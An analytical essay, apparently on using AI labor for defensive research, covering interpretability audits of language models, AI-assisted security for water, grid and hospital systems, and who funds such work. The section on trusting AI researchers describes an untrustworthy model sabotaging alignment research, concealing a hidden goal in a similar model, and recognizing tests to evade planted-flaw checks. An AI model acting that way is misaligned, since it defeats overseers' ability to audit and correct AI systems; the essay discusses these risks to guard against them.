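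These negative results come from cases where the cause was visible in the prompt and an experiment could confirm it. People need interpretability most when no such experiment is possible, for instance to learn whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. Still, there is little reason yet to trust a tool in those harder cases if it adds nothing in the easy ones.

### Planting the answer in advance

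The hidden-motive game and AuditBench get around the lack of a checker by using models whose flaws the researchers planted, so they know the right answer and can count successes. But planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Narrow training tends to leave a concept active where it doesn't belong, and a tool can pick it out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is why the same kinds of tools did well in earlier games but didn't help with natural behavior.

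*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a test with known answers that researchers don't have to plant. Bazzani and Mossing gave the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B essays by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. It was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays, so the descriptions had brought out information that the model had picked up but could not report when asked.

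The two researchers also reduced the number of false statements. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a second model to reward claims it could verify and penalize those it could refute. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague statements are hard to refute.

The descriptions improved on every measured ability during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and at placing a text in its historical period. They also stopped getting better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is close to what an auditor would want to know.

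### Changing the model and watching the result

Interventions such as the Texas experiment give the best evidence because the result comes from the original model. They are also easy to set up with natural language autoencoders. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activations mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but this worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

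Even when an intervention succeeds, researchers can disagree about what the activation represents. When the researchers made a test more realistic, signs that the model had recognized it tended to become rarer. This fits the idea that the activation represents a suspicion of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing "artificial-sounding prompt" would change in the same way. Separating the two explanations would require prompts that sound artificial but clearly aren't tests, and tests that sound natural. Agents could produce thousands of such prompts, so automated research can improve how explanations are checked as well as produce more of them.

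### Whether to trust an AI researcher

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of tasks without a clear standard of success, such as deciding whether an audit was thorough enough. Agents could make mistakes in these tasks that reviewers miss, which would result in a persuasive assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

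An untrustworthy model could do more damage by skewing the research on purpose, for example by failing to report signs of a hidden goal in a model like itself. Developers can have models from different companies repeat the same audit. They can also mix in models with planted flaws to check whether the auditor reports them. This second safeguard works only if the auditor can't tell which models have planted flaws. That is hard to guarantee, because models in Anthropic's own audits have shown signs of recognizing tests.

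Results that don't depend on the agent's judgment are safer to rely on. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the outcome is a count of how often a behavior occurred, and a dishonest agent cannot change the count if someone else runs the prompts. The agent could still choose uninformative experiments, so people would have to review its choices, but that is much less work than repeating the whole investigation.

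### The same labor builds stronger models

An agent that can study a model's activations can also help build the next model. Interpretability research can help with this too, since finding the faulty training data behind the Russian answers made Claude a better product. Critics of automated safety research therefore worry that it will come alongside an even faster race to build models that nobody understands.

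The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, accepts the danger but concludes that people should "try extremely hard" to use AI labor on the problem. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* explains the reasoning with two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more powerful, and another in which it speeds up the work that keeps people safe, such as alignment research. Refusing to automate safety research would leave it to humans working at their old pace while the first loop continued. Carlsmith also wants developers to limit how fast capabilities grow, particularly during a period when models are good enough to help a great deal with safety but not yet powerful enough to escape control.

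Automation may not speed up model development and interpretability research equally. As an invented example, suppose a much more powerful model is due in 24 months, and a method good enough to audit it would take 36 months at the old pace. If automation makes both kinds of research four times faster, the model arrives in 6 months and the method in 9, which is still too late. But if work on the model becomes only twice as fast, because it has to wait for computing power, the model takes 12 months. If research labor makes up 90% of the interpretability project and becomes ten times faster, the method is ready in about 7 months, early enough to audit the model. But if a third of that labor is checking that people must still do by hand, the method takes about 17 months, which is again too late. Better ways of checking explanations could therefore matter more than additional agents to produce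 them.

A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives reasons to expect alignment research to be harder to automate than capabilities research. Developers can measure progress in capabilities by revenue or other objective results, but they must judge alignment by fallible human opinion. They can also usually recover from a failed attempt to build a stronger model, whereas a serious failure of alignment might be permanent. In the paper itself, Carlsmith examines how automating alignment research could fail and still thinks it has a real chance of working. One suggestion in the paper is to begin with empirical research, where experiments can correct mistakes. By that standard, auditing models for planted flaws is a better starting point for agents than writing an overall argument that a model is safe.

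### Open models and the cost of computing

Outside researchers need open-weight models for most of this work. Companies that offer a model only as an online service normally give users its text but not its activations. With an open-weight model, anyone can read the activations, change them or train a copy with a planted flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and several trained autoencoders for open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability research, lets people try these autoencoders in a browser and accepts new ones from the public. A Danish-funded project has since used the autoencoder method in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

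Results from open models may not carry over to the strongest closed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify a writer's native language from an essay far better than Qwen could, so Bazzani and Mossing could no longer use the task to test for knowledge a model has but cannot report. Researchers will need new tests as models improve, and only the developer and people it gives access to can run them on a closed model.

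Computing power is the other limit. Training a natural language autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the first stage of training. A university could afford that, but the cost rises steeply with the size of the model. Using the autoencoder is also expensive because it writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines. Examining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take 5 million tokens of output. At $25 per million, the price Karvonen and colleagues paid for Claude Opus output, that would cost $125, compared with $1–2 for one of their experimental investigations.

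Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and writing one description for each group. Groups of 64 would reduce the 10,000 descriptions to 157. This works for something that spans a whole passage, such as an invented test result, but it blurs anything that shows up at a single token. An agent could use the averaged descriptions to choose suspicious passages and then examine those token by token.

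A model's developer can put a new method to use quickly by applying it before the next release. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before it published the method. Customers and governments wait longer for independent evidence, because they must either trust the developer's results or persuade the developer to let outside auditors in.

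## Protecting power grids, water systems and hospitals

Power grids, water systems and hospitals run on software, so cheaper ways of finding and repairing flaws should help them too. But much of their equipment controls physical processes that cannot stop for an update, and many operators have no dedicated security staff. Automated research would greatly speed up the analysis and planning behind their defenses, but it would do little to speed up delivering new equipment or installing fixes, which often take longer.

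### Computers that run pumps and breakers

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off. In a waterworks it might start a pump when a tank is 40% full and stop it at 90%. An attacker who can change those two numbers can drain the tank or make it overflow. Engineers call such equipment operational technology to distinguish it from office computers.

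Plants often keep a controller for decades, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates years ago. SecurityBrief explains that operators also get few chances to patch this equipment and cannot easily take it offline. An update may require a restart, so a plant that supplies a town around the clock needs a second controller to take over or someone to run the pumps by hand. Some plants wait for a planned shutdown.

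About 45,000 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the CyberScoop opinion article *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural water utilities usually have no security experts on staff.

In late July 2026, intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and about 12 states then reported similar activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). By August 10, officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed it. The attackers disrupted controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Federal agencies advised utilities to disconnect such equipment where feasible and to use strong passwords, which security experts have long recommended.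 CyberScoop reports that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic protections, though that figure comes from a senator's press release and is only a rough guide. More research would not have stopped these attacks, because they exploited such simple weaknesses.

### Reading old controller code

Other weaknesses do need research. A controller runs the manufacturer's built-in software, whose source code is usually unpublished. It also runs a program written for the particular plant, sometimes by a contractor who left no notes. An AI agent could turn that program into a readable description, list everything that can start or stop each pump, and look for flaws.

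There is little evidence so far of how well AI tools find vulnerabilities in industrial systems. Dragos, a company that protects these systems, joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing and is using Claude Mythos Preview to search its own products for flaws. It points out that most AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were built and tested on ordinary computer systems.

In September, the security company Forescout tested AI on closed-source industrial devices. Its researchers tried to adapt an attack on one controller to work on another. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes this use of AI as possible but not yet worth the trouble for criminals. Defenders face some of the same difficulties, since they too must understand the device without its source code and test their ideas on real hardware.

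CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in August that hackers were already using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers, ITPro reports. The scripts draw on public information about known weaknesses, so even a modest model can save an attacker a lot of work.

### Rebuilding an attack in three hours

The clearest gain for defenders comes from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). After an attack, other operators usually receive only a written account. To test whether their own defenses would stop the same attack, someone has to reconstruct it, which can take 100 separate steps, weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars.

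PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA, an agent based on Claude that does most of the work of reproducing a cyberattack to test defenses. A defender describes the attack in plain English. ALOHA works out the steps, runs the attack against an isolated copy of the system, and corrects its own errors. The defenders then add protections and have ALOHA attack again.

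In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, ALOHA took three hours to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps. By PNNL's own estimate, people would have taken weeks. If that means two working weeks, or 80 hours, ALOHA was about 27 times faster. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the test took place in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4. That model is far weaker than current ones, so a repeat today might go better.

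Cheaper reconstructions could also help more than one operator. A company that has spent tens of thousands of dollars reconstructing an attack has little incentive to share the details. A public laboratory could test each new attack once and tell every utility with the same equipment which protections worked, though the utilities would still have to install them.

### How one failed line can black out a city

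Grid planners spend much of their time on cascading failures. Suppose three power lines supply a city, each carrying 60 megawatts with a safe limit of 80. If one fails, the other two have to carry 90 each. Automatic switches disconnect them to prevent damage, and the city loses all 180 megawatts.

An attacker could disable several parts of a grid at once, so planners need to know which combinations are dangerous. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs of lines that could fail together. At one second per simulation, a single computer would take 19 months to test every pair, but a thousand computers could finish in 14 hours. The work that requires skill is building an accurate model, correcting faulty data and deciding what to change. AI agents could do much of this work if utilities gave them access to detailed network data, which many keep secret for good reason.

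Manufacturers could also use research labor to design safer defaults, such as a controller that refuses connections from the internet until its owner sets a strong password. These defaults would spread slowly. If plants replace their controllers every 20 years, only about a quarter of controllers will have the new design after five years. A separate device that filters traffic could protect older controllers sooner. DARPA has funded research on hardware that would let grid equipment send out data without letting a remote intruder take control, but someone would have to install it at each site.

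### Restarting a dead grid on Plum Island

DARPA's RADICS program, which ran from 2016 to 2020, worked on restoring power while an attack was still under way. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start their pumps and fans. After a total blackout, operators therefore begin with a generator that can start by itself and use it to power a line to the next station, then the next. They must balance supply and demand at every step, or the restarted part of the grid may fail again.

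A cyberattack makes restoring power harder because the instruments may be wrong. Walter Weiss, who ran the program, said that an attack can "make the grid not tell you the truth". If the control room's displays show that a dead substation has power, nobody will try to restore it.

DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes a small grid that researchers built on Plum Island, off New York, with miniature substations and the kinds of equipment utilities commonly use. Utility staff tried to restart the grid while a team of skilled hackers attacked it. The goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider.

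After seven exercises, the program had several results:

- Its tools could detect attacks on grid equipment. One sensor picked up a controller's radio emissions from a distance and used them to recognize unusual software.
- In the last exercise, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves, without relying on the researchers.
- Carnegie Mellon University built a program that models a grid's power flows in seconds or minutes on a laptop, a job that used to take several days.
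- Some of the technology went into a commercial monitoring system, which utilities were already using by early 2021.

DARPA reports no restoration times that show whether a real grid could meet the seven-day goal. According to T&D World, no one had tried a restart involving several utilities after a cyberattack outside these exercises. Responders also lacked a good way to examine an infected controller, because grid devices were not built to preserve evidence and are hard to remove. One of the research teams designed a port that would give investigators access, but manufacturers would have to add it to their products.

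The modeling program is an example of research that can save time in a future emergency. If building the model took three of the seven days and everything else had to wait for it, having the model in minutes would let operators restore power in about four days. AI agents could also prepare a restart plan for every utility and update it whenever equipment changes. Operators would still need to practice restarting the grid. The Energy Department now runs such training, called Liberty Eclipse, which grew out of the DARPA exercises, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

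### The speed-up for analysis and for equipment

The formula gives very different results for these tasks. The labor shares below and the 20 weeks for the controller are assumptions. The transformer row includes 12 weeks for engineering, 128 for delivery and 12 for installation.

| Task | Assumed labor share | Time now | Time with labor 10 times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing a controller and designing a fix | 0.9 | 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 5.3 |
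| Developing and testing grid recovery tools, as in RADICS | 0.5 | 4 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 |
| Getting an existing patch installed in a hospital | 0.1 | 491 days | 447 days | 1.1 |
| Replacing a large transformer | 0.08 | 152 weeks | 141 weeks | 1.1 |

Much of the gain in the first row disappears if the fix has to wait for a planned shutdown. If the wait is a year, the total time from starting the analysis to protecting the plant falls from 72 weeks to 56, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

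### Transformers that take years to arrive

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and the largest ones weigh hundreds of tons. If an attack destroys one and the utility has no spare, full service may not return until a factory fills earlier orders and builds a replacement.

The average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 for the generator step-up units that connect power stations to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who said that high-capacity units could take as long as four years. That figure is the top of the range, so it doesn't prove that the typical wait has grown.

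Waits for large transformers have grown because factories haven't kept up with demand. Between 2019 and 2025, demand rose by 274% for generator step-up units and by 116% for substation transformers. Power Magazine reports that prices for power transformers have risen 77% since 2019. More factory capacity can shorten the wait, but it takes years to build. The smaller distribution transformers near homes are much easier to get. EE Power reports that the wait for them was about 30 weeks in mid-2025, down from more than 100 in 2023.

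Research could reduce the need to wait for replacement transformers. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order for a particular site, so a spare from one substation may not fit another. AI agents could help engineers design a few standard models that many substations could share, and calculate how many spares a region needs and where to keep them. But factories would have to build those spares before an attack, and they already have more orders than they can fill.

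### Hospitals that take 491 days to patch

In August 2025, Jen Roberts of ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, said that "it takes 491 days on average to patch software" in health care. Roberts was speaking at the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which ARPA-H helped fund, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. The article doesn't explain how the average was calculated. The 491 days could start when a flaw is discovered or when a patch is released, and patching times could differ greatly between office computers and medical devices.

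Either way, writing the patch is unlikely to account for most of the 491 days. A hospital usually can't itself change the software in a scanner or infusion pump. It has to wait for the manufacturer, which must check that the update will not affect treatment. Technicians then have to find the affected devices and take each one out of use while they update it.

Agents could help with the informational parts of this work, such as matching a new flaw against the hospital's inventory, ranking the devices by danger to patients and scheduling updates for quiet hours. Halving the delay would take more than faster research labor, and patients would still depend on the flawed software for another eight months.

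### Permission to make changes

Regulatory approval adds to the delay. US regulators may have to review a substantial change to a medical device, and many electric utilities need a state commission's permission before they can charge customers for expensive new equipment. An AI agent can prepare the documents in hours, but this does not speed up the review itself.

The main problem in the water sector is that no one has the authority to require better security. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require it in 2023 by reinterpreting its existing rules, but withdrew the policy after legal challenges and opposition from the water industry. The agency can still require risk assessments and emergency plans from some utilities, but many small ones fall outside its authority.

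### Volunteers for small water utilities

DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, has tried to bring security experts to the smallest operators. Since November 2024, it has sent 27 volunteers to 21 water utilities in seven states, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. The volunteers change default passwords, set up a second login step, map networks and write plans for responding to an attack. Almost none of the utilities had such a plan. Many didn't know which devices they were running, Scientific American reports.

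The help was useful where people had time to act on it. In Wilder, Idaho, a volunteer drew up a list of improvements over a few meetings, and Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works for the town's 1,500 people, carried them out. Johnson then showed officials from neighboring towns how to set up the extra login step. Other utilities dropped out because they had more pressing work, such as replacing lead pipes.

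By August the project had reached about one utility a month. At that rate, reaching 45,000 would take more than 3,700 years. To speed this up, the project and the National Rural Water Association launched the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to monitor small utilities' networks at no cost to the utilities. More than 100 water systems had contacted the center by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). That is roughly 30 a month. Even if every system that made contact signed up, reaching 45,000 at that rate would take over a century.

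Even with free monitoring, some utilities lack the staff to act on alerts. When the software detects a problem, the utility has to fix it or ask for a volunteer. Jake Braun, the project's founder, told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Braun said it could receive alerts all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it".

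### Could AI agents be the missing staff?

The best argument that cheap AI would help small utilities is that each could have its own AI security adviser, even if human experts are scarce. Much of the volunteers' work in Wilder was explaining, and an AI agent could do that for thousands of towns at once. It could also read alerts at night, write the attack-response plan that almost no utility had, and walk an operator through changing a password.

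The operator's time would then limit how fast the work gets done. Suppose a utility needs 40 hours to work out what to do and another 40 to do it, and its operator can spare two hours a week. The job would take 40 weeks. An agent that instantly worked out what to do would cut this to 20, because the operator would still have to find the cables, log in to the old equipment and check that the pumps restart. A visiting technician working full time from the agent's instructions could finish in five days.

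Past offers of free help suggest other obstacles. Franklin's volunteers found that most of the free services from security companies were useless to small utilities. Some required an expensive device, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret. An AI adviser could replace the consultant but not the device. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit that ran its own pilot with water utilities, similarly warns in *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* that "free" is not enough, and recommends hands-on technical help. Experienced operators are also often wary of outsiders, so Franklin relied on the rural water association to vouch for it.

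Texas is testing a more hands-on approach with Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that began on August 31 and offers water utilities security assessments and help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, are providing services, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The state has more than 7,400 public water systems, and eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* questions whether utilities can maintain the protections once the donated help ends. An AI adviser might be most useful for this upkeep, since a utility could keep using it after the technicians had left.

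An agent could also fix some problems remotely if the utility gave it control of the equipment. That would save the operator time, but a mistake could cut off a town's water, and an attacker who took over the agent would gain the same control. An agent that can only read data and give advice is much safer, though it leaves the fixes to the operator.

Larger water utilities are better placed to use AI labor because many have engineers who could act on an agent's findings. About 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems serve most of the US population, yet CyberScoop reports that even these lack the advanced protections common in aviation or finance. Reaching these roughly 5,000 utilities would protect far more people than reaching as many small ones, and would take far fewer visits than reaching all 50,000.

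## Who would pay for the work

Cheap research labor lowers the cost of a defense but doesn't give anyone a reason to buy it. Companies already pay to protect the software and AI models they own. Shared software, disease surveillance and small water utilities depend on governments and donors, who have promised far more than they have granted. Much of the promised support is free AI use, which doesn't pay the people who check results, collect samples or install equipment.

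### Why a cheap defense can lack a buyer

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same free library, and repairing its flaws would cost $50,000 and save each company $50 in expected damage, or $500,000 in total. Somebody should make the repairs, but no company will spend $50,000 to save $50, and each can hope that another will pay. Economists call such repairs a public good because people can benefit without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

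If agents cut the cost to $5,000, the companies still have the same reason to wait unless one of them would save more than that by itself. A company that runs the library on enough servers to save $10,000 will now pay for the repairs alone, and everyone else will get them free. Google's rewrite of the GIF library worked roughly like this. Cheap labor can produce some public goods without a new funder, but mostly where one very large user depends on them.

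Defenses are also hard to fund because their success is hard to show. A health agency that has sequenced sewage for ten years without finding a new virus can't point to an outbreak it prevented, and it competes for money with crowded hospitals. Funding can be precarious even for well-known shared resources. The CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, which the whole security industry uses, depends on a US government contract that came within a day of lapsing in April 2025.

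In medicine, the people who most need a product often can't pay much for it. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Shingles is common among older people in rich countries, while tuberculosis mostly kills people in poorer ones. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, two large charities, later agreed to spend about $550 million on the tuberculosis vaccine's final trial, a cost that cheaper design work would have done little to reduce.

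### Where companies do pay

Companies pay readily when they own what is at risk. Mozilla fixed Firefox, GitHub rewrote its own software, and Anthropic audits its own models before releasing them. Legal liability could lead more companies to pay. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, will require companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Those companies must also take care over the open-source components they build in, so some may start paying for repairs that volunteers now do for free.

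Moulange sees another advantage in paying customers, who stop paying if a tool doesn't help them. Academic tools for vaccine design are often poorly documented, and their developers may never have asked whether vaccine makers want them. Where no market exists, Moulange wants funders to check demand first, give defenders early prototypes, and run trials that measure how much a tool helps them.

| Case | Who pays now | What lacks a paying customer |
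|---|---|---|
| Proving software correct | Companies with valuable products | Shared libraries that nobody owns |
| Repairing existing flaws | Companies, for their own code | Projects run by volunteers |
| Rewriting unsafe code | Companies, for code they run | Neglected libraries |
| Detecting new pathogens | Public health agencies and donors | Routine searches for unknown viruses |
| Vaccines and drugs | Drug companies for common diseases, governments in emergencies | Prototypes for viruses that may never spread |
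| Interpreting AI models | AI developers, for their own models | Independent audits |
| Power, water and hospitals | Larger operators | Small water utilities |

The three software cases and interpretability have private customers, but they pay only for work on code or models they own. Pathogen detection and preparation for new viruses have almost no private customers and rely on public money or donations. A water utility's ability to pay depends mainly on its size.

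### What governments have paid for

DARPA pays for prototypes. Its AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years, and at the end the agency and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that applied their systems to real infrastructure software. Funding prototypes suits research that nobody has tried before, but it leaves open who will run the systems every week for the following ten years.

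Other parts of the US government have cut back on defensive research. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Moderna had used the same technology to design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in 2020. The department let a few late-stage contracts finish but ruled out new mRNA projects. Three months earlier, it had canceled an award of more than $700 million for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine. CEPI, the vaccine funder behind the 100 Days Mission, then offered up to $54.3 million for that vaccine's final trial. This kept the vaccine in development, but CEPI cannot afford to replace the US government as a customer for all such vaccines.

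CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That September it also stopped funding a center that had given state and local governments free threat warnings, and the center began charging for membership. Small towns tend to drop out when a service stops being free.

Britain has been moving in the other direction. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out the defensive spending in October's Budget:

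- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures;
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy;
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" run partly by AI agents, including £25 million for British companies with new ideas.

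These are plans, and most of the money has not yet reached anyone who could use it. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the government named no director, site or start date for the lab and did not say how many years the £100 million has to last. It would be a large sum for the field if spent over two years, but a modest one if spread over ten.

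The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment research projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The money came from several governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In February, the UK government promised a second round in the summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the institute's page *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026.

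### A funder that stopped paying for what AI would do anyway

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research, has already changed its spending because it expects cheap automated research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program aims to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA had planned to give £18 million of this to a single nonprofit to train AI models for this purpose.

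ARIA canceled the award shortly before applications closed. In an interview published in November 2025, the program's director said that the last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that many of the needed abilities would probably arrive "by default" (ARIA, 2025). A dedicated team would have spent £18 million to get them slightly earlier.

The program shifted its effort to tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. This shift fits ARIA's rule, which Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI*, of backing capabilities that are unlikely to exist without the agency's help. It also fits the evidence from formal verification, where agents now write the proofs and people struggle to decide what to prove.

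Other funders could apply the same test to their grants. If a project mainly develops a general AI skill, the funder may get that skill for free by waiting a year. Waiting would save little on a sewage sampler, a clinical trial or a trusted reviewer's salary. Even for a general skill, waiting makes sense only if the skill arrives without the funder's help and the delay does no serious harm.

### Gifts of AI use

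AI companies have become large donors to defensive work, mostly by giving away their own product. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, compared with $4 million in money. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of that money was for two open-source security groups and $1.5 million was for the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run much of the internet's data processing. The Apache Software Foundation added $250,000 from another donor and hopes to raise $10 million over at least three years, so it began with less than a fifth of its target.

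Much larger recent pledges are also mostly in kind. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to protecting water utilities, electric grids, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The pledge consists of subsidized access to the company's security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI also promised Britain's biosecurity lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised it up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help. Nvidia pledged $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research, or $50 million a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

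Credits are most useful where research labor is most of the work. A group studying the internals of AI models could use almost any amount of computing, and so could a team proving software libraries correct. The biosecurity lab will find credits harder to use. They may make up two thirds of its £300 million, but its first two tasks, early detection and faster vaccine development, both need laboratory staff, sequencing and volunteers, which the £100 million in public money has to cover. The donors set the prices of what they give, so a $100 credit probably costs a company less than $100 to supply. The recipient can't spend it on a competitor's model or on wages.

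Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered free AI subscriptions to open-source maintainers. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) describes six free months of either company's $200-a-month plan, worth $1,200 per person. Anthropic's offer was for projects with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, or a million downloads from npm, a store of JavaScript packages. These thresholds favor popular projects, and a C library built into home routers may have few stars and no npm downloads even if millions of people depend on it.

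Even with funding, defensive programs can't always get the best models. Moulange complained that people working on pandemic preparedness had no special access to them, and that government defenders were often the last to get new AI. OpenAI has since begun to address this by opening its specialized biology model to vetted developers and US government partners, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026).

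### Philanthropy and brokers

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest promise. In 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to minimize the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year. That $1 billion also has to cover work on curing diseases and on the effects of AI on jobs.

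| OpenAI Foundation grants | Amount |
|---|---|
| Community nonprofits, two rounds from December 2025 | $50 million |
| Community nonprofits, October 2026 | $50 million |
| Public datasets for health research, September 2026 | over $125 million |

These grants come to about $225 million, or 0.9% of the $25 billion. This understates the total because it leaves out the foundation's Alzheimer's program and its work on AI resilience. The community grants go to groups such as local newspapers and arts organizations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026) and have little to do with defense. The health datasets are more relevant. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies them with the public-goods argument that some very valuable data may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for collecting it. The datasets would also ease a shortage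 of data that extra research labor cannot fix.

Smaller funds have a better record of paying researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several charities set up in 2023, has a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Presumably at least some of the rejected proposals were good. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the biggest private funders of both AI safety and biosecurity, and in 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Such a fund can pay salaries, unlike a company offering credits. But when a field has only a few donors, a laboratory can be forced to close if one of them withdraws its funding.

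Someone also has to turn a large commitment into projects. IFP, the think tank that published the Great Refactor, tries to do this through the Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals for things the United States should build before advanced AI arrives and that no one will otherwise build fast enough. IFP accepts pitches at any time, pays $10,000 for a published proposal, and offers to help authors develop their ideas and find funders.

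So far, the route has produced plans more reliably than funding for them. The Great Refactor set out a detailed budget of $98 million, but almost a year after publication it had no apparent funder. A $10,000 fee pays for writing a proposal, which then has to compete for about $100 million. In January, IFP (2026) told prospective authors that more than $25 billion was "flowing into" AI resilience and AI for science. Most of that appears to have been the OpenAI Foundation's commitment, which had no timetable, and much of the money was therefore not yet being paid out.

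### What a million dollars buys

Suppose a donor has $1 million to repair flaws in open-source software. Using AI to find a flaw and draft a patch costs $150, about what the teams in DARPA's contest spent per task. A skilled reviewer then needs half a day to check the patch and get it accepted, which costs about $455 if reviewers cost $200,000 a year and work 220 days.

Each repaired flaw costs $605, so the donor can pay for about 1,650 repairs. Three quarters of the money goes to people. The table shows what happens when one of the two costs falls.

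| | AI cost per flaw | Human cost per flaw | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $150 | $455 | 1,650 |
| AI ten times cheaper | $15 | $455 | 2,130 |
| Review twice as fast | $150 | $227 | 2,650 |
| Both | $15 | $227 | 4,130 |

Making the AI ten times cheaper adds 29% to the number of repairs, while halving the review time adds 60%. If the donor spent everything on AI, the agents would produce more than 6,600 patches that maintainers would have to review for free.

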